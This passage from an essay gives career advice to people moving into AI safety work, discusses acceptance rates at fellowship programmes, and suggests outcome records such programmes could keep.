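Most of the practical advice to individuals favours testing the work before committing permanently. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, told Coefficient Giving that a careers call with 80,000 Hours had corrected Nanda's mistake of trying to be certain about a lifelong career in AI safety, when the sensible step was to gather information. After almost accepting a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street, Nanda spent a year on three AI safety internships. Two went fairly badly, but by the end of the year Nanda knew what the work involved and had realistic job options.

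Marius Hobbhahn also moved in stages. Hobbhahn began safety research during a doctorate, with a grant that eased worries about money. The next steps were pausing the doctorate to join MATS in early 2023 and later founding Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. These two cases show that trying the work first can lead to an important career, but the grantmaker chose the cases partly because they turned out well. No published study seems to compare people who quit at once with similar people who tested their fit first.

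Acceptance rates provide better support. cleverhack cites rates of about 3 to 10 per cent for selective full-time programmes, near 1.6 per cent for Anthropic's fellowship, and closer to 20 per cent for part-time remote programmes. Someone with a 5 per cent chance at each of five full-time programmes would have only a 23 per cent chance of getting into at least one, even if the decisions were independent. One application to a part-time programme would give nearly the same chance and would not require leaving a job. Strong candidates have better odds, but someone who became interested last month has little way of knowing whether they are one.

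Quitting first makes more sense for someone with savings, a firm offer, or work they can start without anyone's permission, such as a campaign. It may also become necessary, because BlueDot won't fund people who keep even a part-time job, and MATS expects 40 hours a week, with exceptions for a few very strong candidates. Someone could take a short leave of absence for a MATS fellowship and use it as the test before quitting. BlueDot warns grant applicants against spending "six months alone with a laptop" and tells them to talk to people, try short projects and apply for jobs.

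If the shorter forecasts are right, the test has to be quick, because four months of evening study would take almost a third of the 13 months left before the end of 2027. A reasonable compromise is to do a small project within a few weeks, ask someone in the field to judge it, and apply to several programmes while still employed.

Some people should stay where they are. One commenter under the Coefficient Giving essay had met dozens of people who seemed to feel pressure to work on AI whatever their skills. The commenter asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless or working in public health should switch. A fieldbuilder replied that not everyone should, but that many capable people hold back because they underrate themselves, and mentioned two doctors from public health who now do exceptional work on AI risk. Two successes don't show that most such moves are worthwhile.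 Programmes can help people decide by publishing their acceptance rates and telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came.

### The records programmes should keep

Much of this planning rests on guesses because programmes rarely record why people came or follow up those they reject. Besides asking every applicant what prompted the decision to look for work in AI safety, and when, a programme could record:

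- the month they first took an interest in AI safety
- what they would do without a place
- whether they got in, and how selectors rated them
- whether they were doing AI safety work one year and three years later, and if not, why

MATS already asks residency applicants what they would do if they didn't get a place. Kidd has suggested a long-term study comparing the results of MATS, SPAR and other programmes, and a shared form would make that much easier. With applicants' consent, programmes could also match names, so that someone who applied to five would count once.

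The follow-up should count people who can't be found as "unknown" rather than leave them out. A search of public job profiles would find many who ignore a survey. Comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off would also be useful, since they should be similar apart from getting a place. If both groups were equally likely to be in the field three years later, the programme probably added few people, though it may still have trained participants better or brought them in sooner.

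Someone who applies in summer 2027 won't reach the three-year mark until 2030, which is too late to guide anything if the shorter forecasts are right. But the people who applied to MATS in spring 2023, just after GPT-4's release, reached that mark in spring 2026. MATS could look up all 461 of them now, including the roughly 390 it rejected, and compare their current jobs with what they wrote on their application forms.
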